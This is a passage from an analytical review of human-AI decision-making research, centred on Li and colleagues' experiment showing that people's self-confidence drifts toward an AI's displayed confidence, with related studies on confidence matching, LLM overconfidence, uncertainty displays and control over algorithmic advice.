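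Li and colleagues also compared participants with each other. In stage 1, the more accurate participants tended to be slightly more confident (r = 0.172, p = 0.005). The correlation was no longer significant in stage 2 (r = 0.058) or stage 3 (r = 0.025), and they interpret this loss as a sign of poorer calibration. But a correlation can lose significance without changing much. A rough test that treats the stages as independent samples gives p ≈ 0.18 for the drop from stage 1 to stage 2 and p ≈ 0.09 for the drop from stage 1 to stage 3. The experiment therefore provides only weak evidence that self-confidence became less informative.

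### The AI won most disagreements

The 90 people in advisor mode, who could accept or reject the AI's answer, judged 40 profiles each in stage 2, which makes 3,600 decisions. Li and colleagues sort them into three outcomes:

| First answer | Final answer | Share of decisions | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI | Agreed with the AI | 69.056% | 2,486 |
| Disagreed | Agreed | 19.056% | 686 |
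| Either | Disagreed | 11.888% | 428 |

These figures give only a lower limit for the switch fraction, because the number of initial disagreements is unknown. Some of the 428 final disagreements may come from people who first agreed with the AI and then moved away from it. If nobody did this, all 428 were disagreements from the start, and the switch fraction was:

686 ÷ (686 + 428) = 686 ÷ 1,114 ≈ 61.6%

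If anyone did, there were fewer initial disagreements and the fraction was higher, so participants adopted the AI's answer in at least about 62% of the cases where they first disagreed with it.

When the AI and the person disagreed, the AI was usually right. In a yes-or-no task, exactly one of them is right in each disagreement. The AI was right on 80% of profiles. If people's first answers in advisor mode were about as accurate as the overall average of 63.85%, the cases where only the AI was right exceeded those where only the person was right by about 16% of all decisions. The two disagreed in at most 31% of decisions, so the AI was right in at least 76% of the disagreements. Someone who couldn't tell its good answers from its bad ones would therefore have done best to switch every time.

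Participants' confidence was much closer to the AI's in their final answers (an average gap of 2.98 points) than in their first answers (7.94 points). Li and colleagues suggest that people who weigh an AI's advice also adopt some of its confidence. In support, they report a smaller gap when the final answer agreed with the AI (3.28 points) than when it disagreed (6.82 points).

Part of that difference may be a statistical artefact. A typical participant ended up disagreeing with the AI on only about five profiles and agreeing on 35. An average of five ratings fluctuates more than an average of 35, and since the gap is measured without regard to direction, fluctuations either way make it larger.

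### How seeing an AI's confidence could lower deference

Li and colleagues' explanation of their advisor data implies that alignment reduced deference. Participants with poorer calibration rejected correct advice more often (r = 0.335 between the ECE and under-reliance), followed wrong advice less often (r = −0.234 for over-reliance), and gave less accurate final answers (r = −0.215). Most participants were type B, for whom poorer calibration means higher confidence. The researchers infer that the AI's confidence raised people's own and made them stick to their own answers.

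Suppose a participant starts out 70% sure on a typical profile, then becomes 75% sure after repeatedly seeing the AI report about 80% confidence. Their judgement is no better than before, but the AI's confidence has raised their own, so they are less willing to defer to it the next time they disagree.

This can happen even if high confidence makes a particular recommendation more persuasive. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles with advice from a simulated AI that described its confidence as high, medium or low. People accepted the advice more readily when the AI expressed high confidence, even when the advice was wrong. An AI's confidence on the current question may thus encourage people to accept its answer, while its confidence on earlier questions makes them surer of their own. Whether people defer more or less overall would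 depend on which effect is larger, and Li and colleagues' design cannot show which is.

Other studies support the idea that confident people defer less. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), each additional point of confidence before receiving advice was associated with about 42% lower odds of adopting a conflicting AI recommendation (odds ratio 0.58, 95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.75). *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) reports that people who had been more confident in themselves were less likely to delegate the next task to the AI, even after controlling for how accurate they believed the AI to be.

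The claim that the AI caused this confidence is harder to defend, because Li and colleagues' correlations compare different people within one stage. Someone who was already overconfident before the experiment would have a high ECE and might also ignore good advice, whatever the AI displayed. A better test would be whether the participants whose confidence rose most between stages 1 and 2 also rejected the most advice.

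In *The Impact and Feasibility of Self-Confidence Shaping for AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Takayanagi, Hashimoto and colleagues (2025) studied interventions that directly move people's self-confidence to a chosen level. From experiments with 121 people, they estimated that these interventions could reduce both over-reliance and under-reliance, improving the joint performance of people and AI by nearly 50% at best. If that is right, designers can raise or lower deference by changing people's self-confidence.

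In peer mode, where the rule compares the two confidence levels, poor calibration also correlated with lower accuracy (r = −0.425), about twice as strongly as in advisor mode.

### Does exposure matter more than control?

NUS Computing's *When AI Confidence Rubs Off on Us* (2025), a feature from the university where most of the researchers work, draws a broad lesson from the comparison of modes: "It wasn't about control—it was about exposure." Li and colleagues similarly claim that self-confidence changes whenever people observe an AI's confidence, "regardless of the form of collaboration or even the presence of collaboration".

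Their reasoning, extended to deference, looks like this:

1. People in all three modes saw the AI's confidence.
2. Seeing it moved their self-confidence toward it.
3. The modes differed in how much control people had.
4. Self-confidence moved equally far in every mode.
5. The further self-confidence moves toward the AI's, the more people defer.
6. Therefore, exposure to an AI's confidence affects deference more than control over the decision does.

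#### What people had seen when they answered

In all three modes, participants saw the AI's confidence for each profile only after stating their own, and the researchers compared these self-confidence ratings. Any influence from the AI therefore had to carry over from earlier profiles, and on the first profile of stage 2, participants had not yet seen anything from the AI. NUS Computing's description, in which participants make their predictions with the AI's estimate in front of them, does not match this order.

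The shift therefore can't come from people copying the number on the screen. But the comparison of modes doesn't show how people react to the AI's confidence on the case in front of them, when they decide whether to accept an advisor's answer. Li and colleagues collected confidence ratings after the AI's answer only in advisor mode, so they couldn't compare that reaction across modes.

It is also uncertain how readily experience with an AI carries over to people's confidence in their next answer. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) tested an AI that sometimes declined to give advice. The AI's abstentions had no detectable effect on how confident people were in their own answers before they received advice. This doesn't contradict Li and colleagues, because declining to answer is a different signal from displaying a percentage, but it shows that experience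 with an AI doesn't always carry over.

#### Whether the AI's confidence caused the shift

Every participant saw the AI's confidence in stage 2. The experiment had no group that worked with the same AI but saw only its answers, and no group that judged all 120 profiles alone, so it can't separate the effect of the displayed confidence from other changes between stages. By stage 2, participants had practised on 40 profiles. They were also judging a different set of profiles, which could have felt easier even if it wasn't.

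Li and colleagues found no significant change in accuracy across the stages (p = 0.874), which they take as preliminary evidence against a learning effect. It's therefore unlikely that people became more confident because they had become better at the task. But familiarity with a task can also raise people's confidence without improving their accuracy.

Some participants whose confidence began above the AI's average became less confident, while some who began below it became more confident. Li and colleagues argue that a general boost from working with an AI can't be the only explanation, because it would raise everyone's confidence.

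Regression to the mean offers another explanation for the falls. A participant's average over 40 profiles depends partly on chance, such as their mood or how they happened to use the slider. People with an unusually high average in stage 1 will tend to have a lower one in stage 2, and people with an unusually low average will tend to have a higher one, even if the AI has no influence. This alone wouldn't shrink the average gap, because chance also moves other people outward. Combined with a general rise in confidence, however, it can produce the whole pattern. Here are four invented participants and an AI with an average confidence of 80%:

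| | Stage 1 | Stage 2, chance changes only | Stage 2, chance changes and a general rise of 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant 1 | 66% | 72% | 75% |
| Participant 2 | 72% | 66% | 69% |
| Participant 3 | 76% | 86% | 89% |
| Participant 4 | 86% | 76% | 79% |
| Average gap to 80% | 8 points | 8 points | 6.5 points |

In the last column, confidence has fallen for the person who started above the AI and risen for two of the three who started below it. The average gap has shrunk even though nobody in this example took the AI's confidence into account. In the real data, only 25 of the 270 participants had a higher average confidence than the AI in stage 2.

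Studies disagree on whether AI assistance raises confidence in general. In *The explanation makes sense* (2026), people who classified news with an AI's help became more confident in all conditions, whether or not the AI's answer matched the reference label. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, average confidence barely changed when people saw the AI's prediction (from 3.66 to 3.61) and rose only after they saw an explanation (to 3.81). Both studies measured confidence after advice, so neither shows directly what happened to people's first answers in the income task.

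*Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) found in one study that self-confidence rose more in people who declined the AI's advice, and so never saw it, than in people who saw it. Its other study found the opposite. If confidence can rise that much without advice, then without a comparison group, a rise between two stages is weak evidence that the advice caused it.

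*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) included a group that saw no information about the AI's uncertainty. This group reported the highest confidence in their own judgement, at 4.28, compared with 4.09 for people who saw the most detailed display. The difference is just under twice its standard error and the analysis was exploratory, but the result suggests that displaying an AI's uncertainty can lower self-confidence as well as raise it.

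The AI's average confidence was also the same for everyone. NUS Computing writes that people adopt an AI's high or low confidence, and *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) cites the experiment for a lasting effect of working with "high-confidence AI", but the experiment had no low-confidence AI for comparison. If one group had worked with an AI that averaged 65% and another with one that averaged 90%, alignment would predict that the groups' self-confidence moved apart, while a general boost would raise both. Because the AI's only average was 80.40% and most participants were below it, the two explanations predict nearly the same result.

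#### Whether the modes differed only in control

Participants had more control in advisor mode than in the other two, but the difference they experienced was smaller than the labels suggest. In advisor mode, people initially disagreed with the AI on at most 12 of the 40 profiles. If the other groups disagreed about as often, the AI, the person and the rule would all have reached the same decision on at least 28 profiles, and people would have noticed a lack of control mainly on the rest.

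Other differences between the modes could also have changed the confidence people reported, for reasons other than alignment. In peer mode, people could get their own answer chosen only by reporting higher confidence. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this may have motivated peers to raise their confidence, and that their design can't distinguish this motive from alignment. Since most participants were less confident than the AI, a tactical increase would have looked like alignment. Peers who trusted the AI more than themselves had an incentive to report lower confidence.

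The separate bonus rule for supervisors may also have kept them more engaged with their own answers. This could have offset a real effect of control and hidden it.

#### Whether confidence moved equally far in every mode

The published test can't show that the modes are practically the same. A non-significant result means that the experiment failed to detect a difference, and a small experiment can easily miss a real one. Showing that the modes are practically the same would require an equivalence test, in which researchers first decide how large a difference has to be to matter and then check whether the data rule out differences of that size. Li and colleagues did not report one.

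The F statistic of 0.514 is also based on the groups' average gaps over all three stages, including stage 1, when no AI had appeared. If the gap in one mode was 3 points smaller than in the others during stages 2 and 3, and the same in stage 1, the average difference over all three stages would be only 2 points. The interaction between stage and mode is more relevant because it measures whether the gap changed more in some modes than in others. Li and colleagues report that this interaction was not significant but don't give its size.

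The experiment could have missed an effect of mode as large as the effect of feedback, which the researchers treat as a main finding. Feedback reduced the stage 2 shift by about 0.21 standard deviations, from 0.527 to 0.315. That comparison had 135 people on each side, while a comparison of two modes had only 90 on each side. A rough calculation from the published statistics suggests that a difference of the same size between two modes would have reached significance slightly less than half the time.

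Li and colleagues give another reason to expect alignment without control. Experiments on pairs of people have found that merely observing someone else's confidence can change one's own, and the researchers see the behaviour of participants who acted as supervisors as evidence that people imitate the confidence they observe. Alignment is therefore plausible in decision-maker mode, but this doesn't show that it is as strong there as in advisor mode.

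#### Whether alignment means deference

Even if all three groups' confidence had moved equally far, this would not show that they deferred equally. Li and colleagues report that most participants' confidence rose toward the AI's, and that this made them less willing to accept its advice. A mode that brought people's confidence closer to the AI's might therefore produce less deference, the opposite of what the argument assumes.

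The experiment provides no direct evidence that the conclusion about exposure and control applies to deference. The advisor group had a switch fraction of at least 62%, but the peer and decision-maker groups have no comparable figure because they didn't give a second answer. Whether they privately accepted the AI's answers more or less often than the advisor group did is unknown.

### A low-stakes task with a single AI

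Li and colleagues caution against applying their findings to other settings. Predicting a stranger's income requires little expertise, and a wrong answer harms nobody. A radiologist or an investor has specialist knowledge to weigh against an AI's confidence, and more to lose from a mistake. Losing control of the decision might also matter much more to them than to people earning a few dollars in an online study.

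The AI showed its confidence only as a percentage. Chatbots based on large language models can also express uncertainty in words, and Li and colleagues note that people may respond differently to verbal expressions of uncertainty. The AI's accuracy was fixed at 80%, well above that of most participants. If people came to think an AI was less accurate than they were, they might ignore both its answers and its confidence.

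Li and colleagues also did not control how difficult individual profiles were, so they could not study the cases that reveal most about deference. For example, they could not examine how confidence changed when participants who were wrong at first switched to the AI's correct answer. Participants' initial answers matched the AI's on most profiles, and the researchers leave open whether alignment would look different if people disagreed with the AI more often.

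## How an AI's stated confidence changes people's own

Unlike Li and colleagues, other researchers have varied the confidence that people see. Seeing a human partner's confidence changes the confidence people report, even when they make no joint decision. Displaying an AI system's confidence has made people surer of themselves in some experiments and less sure in others, and those who became less sure did not always defer more.

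### Confidence matching between people

Psychologists call it confidence matching when partners' confidence ratings become more alike as they work together. Bang and colleagues (2017) studied it in pairs of people making perceptual judgements. Each person gave an answer and a confidence rating, then saw their partner's. A computer took the more confident answer as the pair's decision, the same rule that Li and colleagues later used in peer mode. Partners' ratings were more similar under this arrangement than when people worked alone, according to *How trait confidence and communication shape dyadic decision outcomes and confidence matching* (Blanchard, Aidman and colleagues, 2026).

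That rule gives people a reason to raise their stated confidence to match a more confident partner's. In Bang and colleagues' experiment, matching improved accuracy most when partners were about equally able.

In *Benefits of spontaneous confidence alignment between dyad members*, Pescetelli and Yeung (2022) removed the joint decision. Participants worked alone, then saw a partner's answers and confidence while still submitting their own answers, then worked alone again. Their confidence aligned almost immediately, and Li and colleagues cite the study as evidence that the influence can outlast the interaction. Pescetelli and Yeung suggest that alignment is useful because it removes differences in how sure people generally feel, so the remaining differences depend on the question and better indicate who is right.

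Blanchard and colleagues gave 105 pairs general knowledge questions and measured confidence before and after the partners interacted on each one. Partners' ratings moved closer together whether they discussed their answers or only saw each other's. Bang and colleagues and Li and colleagues measured a different effect, drift, in which people's first ratings become more alike over many questions. Most experiments with AI systems instead measure confidence after people have seen advice on the same question, so the ratings combine people's confidence in their own judgement with their confidence in the advice.

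Blanchard and colleagues cite evidence that when two partners' confidence converges, the less confident one usually gains more confidence than the other loses, and that working in pairs often makes people more confident without making them more accurate. Human pairs therefore show both matching and a general rise in confidence, the same mixture that makes the income experiment hard to interpret.

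### Why people might match

There are at least three reasons why someone might report higher confidence after working with a more confident AI.

People may be imitating the AI's behaviour, perhaps without noticing. Li and colleagues favour this explanation, drawing on the theory that people unconsciously apply social habits to computers.

**Information about difficulty.** The person treats the AI's confidence as evidence of how hard the task is. If a competent partner is usually 80% sure, the profiles may be more predictable than they seemed. It can then be reasonable for the person to become more confident too, although this may still be a mistake.

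A person may report higher confidence without feeling any surer, because they now use the scale differently. They may have learned how others use it, or they may want their answer to count in a joint decision.

These explanations make different predictions:

| Test | Imitation | Information about difficulty | Different use of the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| People learn whether their own answers are right | Matching continues | Matching weakens, because people have better evidence | Matching continues, and may grow if ratings settle a joint decision |
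| People can ask for more evidence before answering | Depends on whether they copy the feeling or only the number | Those who have become surer ask less often | They ask as often as before |
| People know that the partner's confidence is unrelated to difficulty | Matching continues | Matching stops | Matching continues if the ratings still affect a joint decision |

Feedback weakened alignment in the income experiment, as the information explanation predicts, but matching was stronger with feedback in Bang and colleagues' experiment. Their participants had a joint decision to influence, and feedback may have helped them see how to adjust their ratings.

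If both accounts are right, feedback should strengthen matching in peer mode and weaken it in the other two. Li and colleagues found no significant interaction of this kind, but their groups may have been too small to detect one.

### Feeling surer or only reporting it

The best test of these explanations is Friedemann, Bang and Yeung's *Normative and Informational Confidence Matching* (2025), which reports two experiments with final samples of 29 and 59 participants. In the basic task, people decided which of two boxes contained more dots and rated their confidence from 50% to 100%. On two-thirds of the trials, they then saw a partner's answer and confidence.

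Each participant worked with two partners, in random order. Both partners were right about 80% of the time, but one averaged 67% confidence and the other 92%. A computer generated the partners' responses, though participants believed that the partners were earlier participants who were about as good at the task as they were.

Each participant also completed two sessions on different days. In one, they received no feedback and made no joint decisions, and their pay depended partly on how well their confidence matched their accuracy. In the other, they received feedback on every trial, and when they had a partner, the more confident answer became the joint decision.

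People reported higher confidence with the more confident partner in both sessions. Without a joint decision, the difference was 4.5 points in the first experiment and 5.7 in the second. With a joint decision, it was 7.4 and 7.5 points. The partners' average confidence differed by 25 points, so people's own confidence shifted by about a fifth to a third as much. People's accuracy was nearly the same with both partners. Practice and a general boost from having a partner can't easily explain these differences, so this is stronger evidence of a causal effect than the income experiment.

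To test whether people felt surer, Friedemann and colleagues offered them a second, easier look at the display on the remaining third of the trials. The only drawback was the extra time it took, so people who felt sure had less reason to accept. Without a joint decision, people tended to ask for the second look more often when their partner was the less confident one (p = 0.09 and p = 0.10). With a joint decision, the tendency was reversed but not significant.

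The researchers conclude that people's private confidence changed in the first case, but that in the second they mainly changed what they reported. The difference between the two sessions is less certain than this suggests. For the first experiment, the paper reports p < 0.01, but its F(1, 28) = 4.8 corresponds to p ≈ 0.04. In the larger second experiment, p was 0.08.

A further analysis supports strategic reporting more firmly. In the session with joint decisions, people who gave the same confidence rating declined the second look more often when their partner was underconfident. People who reported 75% therefore seem to have felt more certain with a cautious partner than with a bold one. The analysis detected no such difference without joint decisions.

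The first experiment also provides some evidence for the information explanation, because the pattern was weaker among people who had completed the feedback session first. Friedemann and colleagues think these participants already knew how good they were at the task and had less to learn from a partner. The second experiment used a different task in each session, and the order effect was no longer detectable.

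These findings complicate the comparison of an AI's modes, because equal shifts in reported confidence could have different causes. The session without a joint decision resembles watching an AI decide, and the session with one resembles peer mode. The size of the shift did not differ significantly between the two sessions (p = 0.07 and p = 0.14), but its cause may have. Friedemann and colleagues changed the feedback and the pay along with the decision rule, so the decision rule may not be the only reason for any difference between the sessions.

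Someone who feels surer after working with an AI will probably reject more of its advice. Someone who only reports higher confidence, without feeling surer, may accept an AI advisor's advice as readily as before, but their answer will be chosen more often in peer mode.

Changing partners did not make people worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. In a random pair of one right and one wrong answer from the same participant, the right one had the higher confidence about 66% of the time with either partner in the first experiment, and 67% in the second. A person's confidence can shift up or down and remain just as useful for judging which answers are more likely to be right, although their calibration, meaning how closely their confidence matches their accuracy, can still get worse.

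### What an AI's confidence reveals about difficulty

Participants in Friedemann and colleagues' experiments had good reason to learn from their partners because they believed the partners were people of similar skill. An AI's confidence is weaker evidence of how hard a question is for a person, because the AI may find patterns the person can't see or be confident for bad reasons.

Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*, compared people's confidence with that of language models on yes-or-no reasoning questions. An algorithm generated the questions so that the models were unlikely to have seen them in training. Across questions, the correlation between people's average confidence and the models' was only 0.082, so the models' confidence was almost no help in predicting people's.

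The models were also much more overconfident than people. People were right on 66% of the questions and estimated that they were right on 70%. The five models overestimated their accuracy by 20 to 60 percentage points, and the weaker models were about as confident as the stronger ones. *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (2025) also found that models' stated confidence varied fairly little with a task's difficulty and was only weakly related to their accuracy.

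If people used an AI's confidence only to judge how difficult a task is, they would have reason to ignore much of the confidence these models report. The AI in the income experiment was a different kind of system and was much better calibrated on average, so it was more reasonable for participants to learn from its confidence, although that confidence still reflected the AI's abilities rather than their own.

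### Adding confidence to an AI's answer

Two experiments compared people who saw only an AI's answer with people who also saw its confidence. Their results point in opposite directions.

*The Effect of AI Advice on Human Confidence in Decision-Making* (2022) reports a laboratory experiment in which 458 people classified images. Some received no advice, some saw an AI's answer, and some saw both its answer and its certainty. The results suggest that the AI's advice can make people more overconfident, and that showing its certainty as well reduces this effect.

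Sun and colleagues found that showing people an AI's confidence made them more overconfident. Participants answered a question, saw the response of one of three language models, and could then revise their answer and their confidence. A control group could revise without seeing any AI output. The AI's answer alone raised overconfidence by 4.2 percentage points, and the answer with the AI's confidence raised it by 7.6 (p < 0.01 for the difference). Participants' accuracy rose by 5.6 to 7 points, but seeing the AI's confidence added no significant gain.

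More than half of the increase in overconfidence thus occurred without any display of the AI's confidence. A person who sees an AI give the same answer as theirs has some reason to feel surer, but may become too sure. People can also lose confidence without being shown the AI's. Li and colleagues describe an experiment by Chong and colleagues in which this happened when the AI became less accurate. The AI's errors led to more joint mistakes, and negative feedback about those mistakes lowered people's self-confidence.

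Most of the effect in Sun and colleagues' experiment came from questions on which people had been relatively unsure. On these questions, overconfidence rose by 7.0 points when people saw only the AI's answer and by 14.1 points when they also saw its confidence. When people were already relatively sure, neither their accuracy nor their overconfidence changed. If people were simply imitating the AI, some change would be expected here too, unless their confidence was already too close to the AI's to move much.

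The results of the two experiments may be compatible if the effect of a confidence number depends on how sure people assume the AI is when they see no number. People who take an unqualified answer to be almost certain should become less sure when they see 70%, but could become surer when they see 95%. Sun and colleagues counted AI confidence of 80% to 90% as low, and even answers in this range made people more overconfident but no more accurate. The AI in the image experiment may have displayed more moderate or more informative values. The tasks and AI systems also differed, so this is only a possible explanation. Researchers could test it by first asking people how sure they think the AI is, then showing different groups the same answer with a higher or lower number.

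### Uncertainty about answers, steps and words

A language model may be more certain of some claims in an answer than of others. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang gave 192 people medical questions with answers from a language model, and half of the answers were wrong. One group saw no uncertainty information. Another saw one percentage for the whole answer, a third saw percentages for individual reasoning steps, and a fourth saw uncertain words highlighted in red.

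The table shows people's confidence in their own answers (on a five-point scale), how often they agreed with the AI, and how much more confident they were in themselves than in the AI. It gives two sets of values for this confidence gap because those from the paper's exploratory test differ from those implied by the averages in its main analysis.

| Uncertainty shown for | Confidence in own answer | Agreement with the AI | Gap, exploratory test | Gap, from main averages |
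|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.25 | 67.4% | 1.04 | 0.68 |
| Whole answer | 4.09 | 65.7% | 0.78 | 0.60 |
| Reasoning steps | 3.96 | 66.9% | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Single words | 4.16 | 73.0% | 0.83 | 0.55 |

The gap was largest when people saw no uncertainty information and smallest when they saw it for reasoning steps, whichever figures one uses. The researchers attribute the narrowing partly to greater confidence in the AI. The main analysis doesn't support this, because it found no significant differences in that confidence, and the average was slightly lower when uncertainty was shown for reasoning steps (3.44) than when it wasn't shown at all (3.58). The evidence that people became less sure of themselves is stronger.

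This loss of self-confidence did not make people agree with the AI more. People who saw uncertainty for reasoning steps were the least sure of themselves, but they agreed with the AI about as often as people who saw no uncertainty information. Highlighting uncertain words increased agreement without detectably changing self-confidence. All groups saw the same AI answers, so the difference in agreement is evidence that the display affected decisions, even though participants did not record their own answers first.

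People who saw uncertainty for reasoning steps followed the AI's links on 31.8% of questions, compared with 55.7% in the group without uncertainty information. They also searched the web less often. They may have felt that the display made some of this checking unnecessary. Measuring only how often people agreed with the AI would not have revealed this form of reliance. None of the displays detectably improved accuracy.

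The researchers used a bar for the whole answer, a diagram of supporting and opposing arguments for the reasoning steps, and coloured text for the words. The effects may therefore come partly from the format, not only from the level of detail.

### When confidence comes in words

In 2024, Kim and colleagues tested verbal expressions of uncertainty in *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*. According to the summary in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, people relied less on the AI when it was wrong if it used the first-person "I'm not sure, but...". The impersonal "there is an uncertainty, but..." was less effective. Designers can therefore influence reliance through wording without changing the answer.

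Leaving out verbal expressions of uncertainty can also affect people. In *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, a review of research on how people and models judge their own knowledge, Steyvers and Peters (2025) report that people rely heavily on these expressions but models seldom offer them. One likely reason is that developers train models toward answers people prefer, and people tend to prefer answers without hedges. Non-experts may be especially susceptible to the lack of hedges and to other superficial features, such as an answer's length.

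The idea of exposure to an AI's confidence is harder to apply to chatbots. In the income task, the designer could remove the AI's percentage from the screen and leave only its answer. But a chatbot's plain statement may itself sound confident, so people in a "no confidence" condition may still be exposed to some confidence.

A model's stated confidence can also differ from other signals of its uncertainty. Steyvers and Peters note that the probabilities a model assigns to possible answers usually distinguish right answers from wrong ones better than its stated confidence does. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore recommends against presenting high stated confidence as a calibrated probability unless someone has validated it for the specific task and setting.

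*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that models gave higher confidence to an answer when it was presented as their own than when it was presented as the user's, and that this did not make their confidence better calibrated. If a person and an AI work as peers and adopt the answer given with more confidence, this bias would sometimes lead them to choose the AI's answer when the person's was more likely to be right.

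A limited search found no study that repeated Li and colleagues' alignment experiment using a language model. Sun and colleagues' study is the closest, but it measured how confident people were in their revised answers just after they received advice on the same questions. It doesn't show whether working with an overconfident chatbot makes people more confident in their next answer before they see the chatbot's, or whether any such change lasts once they work alone.

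### Does earlier AI advice change later reliance?

*An Experimental Study of AI Decision Support and Human Judgment* (Rønning, 2026), a registered trial from the University of Stavanger, tests whether people who have already received good AI advice are more easily misled by bad advice. Rønning randomly assigned people to two groups and gave them three management cases. One group received helpful AI advice on the first two cases, while the other worked on them alone. On the third case, everyone answered first, then saw the same misleading advice and could revise their answer.

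In the third case, a company has spent $90 million on an AI model and needs another $10 million to launch it, although the launch is forecast to lose money. The AI recommends going ahead to protect the money already spent. The main outcome is how far people move toward this recommendation after reading it. This outcome directly measures a change in people's decisions, unlike the confidence gap in the income experiment.

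The registry entry, last updated on 6 November 2026, lists the trial as completed but gives no results. Rønning aimed for at least 200 people with leadership experience and extended recruitment because it was slow, but ended with 102. Of these, 53 had received the earlier advice and 49 had not. By a rough calculation, groups of this size give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.55 standard deviations, so the trial could easily miss a smaller effect.

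The trial also won't show whether the AI's stated confidence matters, because everyone who received advice got the same prewritten text, with no percentage that varied between groups. If the earlier advice increases later deference, that could be because good advice earned people's trust or because they had practiced revising their answers after reading an AI's recommendation. According to the registration, the comparison is not a pure test of whether trust carries over.

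## Whether having the final say changes what people accept

Who has the final say could change whether people let an AI take part in a decision at all, and how closely they follow the AI once it takes part. Li and colleagues' experiment could not test the first effect, because the researchers assigned the modes, and it measured how closely people followed the AI in advisor mode alone.

Other experiments suggest that people are more willing to use an AI when they keep some control over the result, but that they move further from its answers when they have more freedom to change them. The first effect can outweigh the second, so giving people control can make them defer more overall. Most of the evidence suggests that control does little to help people reject the AI's mistakes.

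### Letting an AI take part

Park and colleagues found that people turned down AI advisors more often when the advisor would act for them (38% of choices) than when they would only consult it (12%), a difference of 26 percentage points (95% confidence interval 20 to 32). The 121 participants answered both questions about the same six tasks, including apologising to someone, choosing a charity and screening job candidates, so the choice of tasks doesn't explain the difference. Only 7 participants would not consult an advisor on any of the tasks, but 28 would not let one act for them on any.

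Participants also considered letting an advisor draft a message that they could edit before sending. They declined in 27% of these choices, although they would have kept the final say. This figure isn't directly comparable with the other two because the drafting tasks were different. In these tasks, participants had to answer friends who had asked them for advice. The third of participants who most strongly ranked one personal value above another declined in 41% of the choices. Some people may not want an AI to write to their friends, however much control they keep.

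All of these choices were hypothetical, and participants made them without seeing how the advisors would handle the new tasks. They also answered questions about both consulting and acting when considering the same tasks, which may have encouraged them to treat the two differently.

*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) tested a similar preference with money at stake. In its first study, 288 people could earn a bonus of up to $5 for accurately predicting how 20 real high-school students had ranked on a maths test, using nine facts about each student. The ranks were percentiles, so a student at the 70th had done better than about 70% of test-takers. A statistical model made predictions from the same facts, and the researchers told everyone that it was off by 17.5 percentiles on average.

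Before seeing any of the model's predictions, three of the four groups had to choose whether their bonus would depend on the model or on their own predictions alone. These groups differed in how much they could change the model's predictions if they chose it. The fourth group didn't have to choose, and saw every prediction and could use it as they liked.

| What participants could do with the model's predictions | Chose the model | Average change by those who used it | Average distance from the model, whole group |
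|---|---|---|---|
| Change nothing | 32% | 0 | about 12.7 |
| Change 10 of the 20 by any amount | 73% | 5.3 | about 8.9 |
| Change each by up to 10 percentiles | 76% | 4.7 | about 8.1 |
| See all of them and change them freely | – | 8.2 | 8.2 |

The last column measures deference across a whole group, including the people who turned the model down. For the first three groups it is a rough calculation from the published averages:

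average distance = share who declined × distance of their own predictions + share who used the model × their average change

People who hadn't seen the model's predictions were 18.7 percentiles away from them on average. If that also holds for those who declined the model in each group, the average distance is 0.68 × 18.7 + 0.32 × 0, or about 12.7, for the first row and 0.24 × 18.7 + 0.76 × 4.7, or about 8.1, for the third. The people who accepted the model on a take-it-or-leave-it basis followed it exactly, but so few accepted it that, on this estimate, their group as a whole stayed furthest from it. Control therefore reduced deference among people who used the model but increased it when those who declined are included.

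Even a little control made people more willing to use the model. In a second study with 816 online workers, 47% chose the model when they couldn't change its predictions, compared with 71%, 71% and 68% when they could change each one by up to 10, 5 or 2 percentiles. The two-percentile option raised uptake by 21 points, though such a small adjustment can do very little about a model that misses by 17.5 percentiles. People given that option moved the predictions by only 1.3 percentiles on average. They seem to have wanted some say in the result, whether or not it let them correct the model's errors.

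People have the same wish when the predictions come from another person. In a further experiment, Dietvorst and colleagues offered participants either the model's predictions or another person's. Letting participants adjust the predictions by up to five percentiles raised uptake from 46% to 69% for the model and from 21% to 41% for the person.

That may explain why a later experiment with the same task found a smaller effect. In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) had 292 people in Switzerland choose between the model's recommendations and another participant's. Participants could not work unaided. Sele and Chugunova told them that the two sources were equally accurate, and used only recommendations that differed by at most two percentiles. People picked the model 66% of the time when the chosen recommendation automatically became their answer, and 7 percentage points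 more often when they could adjust it freely (p = 0.01).

This isn't a direct replication, because participants could adjust whichever source they picked. If being able to adjust a source makes both more attractive, as the earlier experiment found, it should have a limited effect on the choice between them. The 7-point rise measures an extra preference for the model, while the roughly 40-point rise in Dietvorst and colleagues' first study measures people's willingness to give up working alone.

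### How closely people follow it

The people who chose the model in these experiments may have differed from those who didn't, so comparing how far each group changed its predictions is unreliable. Dietvorst and colleagues avoided this problem in a third study, in which 818 people had to use the model for their first ten predictions. The researchers randomly decided whether each person could change the predictions freely, by up to 10 percentiles each, or not at all.

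People who could change the model's predictions freely moved further from them than people who could change them by at most 10 percentiles. People with unlimited control were also less accurate than people who could make no changes (p = 0.021), while those with the limit were about as accurate as the model. People were about equally satisfied with limited and unlimited control, and less satisfied with none.

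Everyone then learned how accurate their predictions had been and chose whether to make ten more alone, by using the model unchanged, or by adjusting it. Having control over the model in the first round made people more willing to give it up. Of those who had been able to adjust the model, 30% now chose to use it unchanged, compared with 12% of those who had been required to use it unchanged. One reason may be that people who had adjusted the model saw how far off their own predictions were, whereas the others had no predictions of their own to compare with the model's.

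Sele and Chugunova found that participants stayed closer to the model's recommendations than to nearly identical ones from a person. Those who could make adjustments were also more confident in the predictions they submitted (48 out of 100, compared with 41), even though their adjustments made the predictions less accurate on average.

None of these experiments shows what people would have privately accepted without the final say. The participants who couldn't change anything never gave a second answer after seeing the model's, so they may have disagreed with many of its predictions.

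### Deciding case by case

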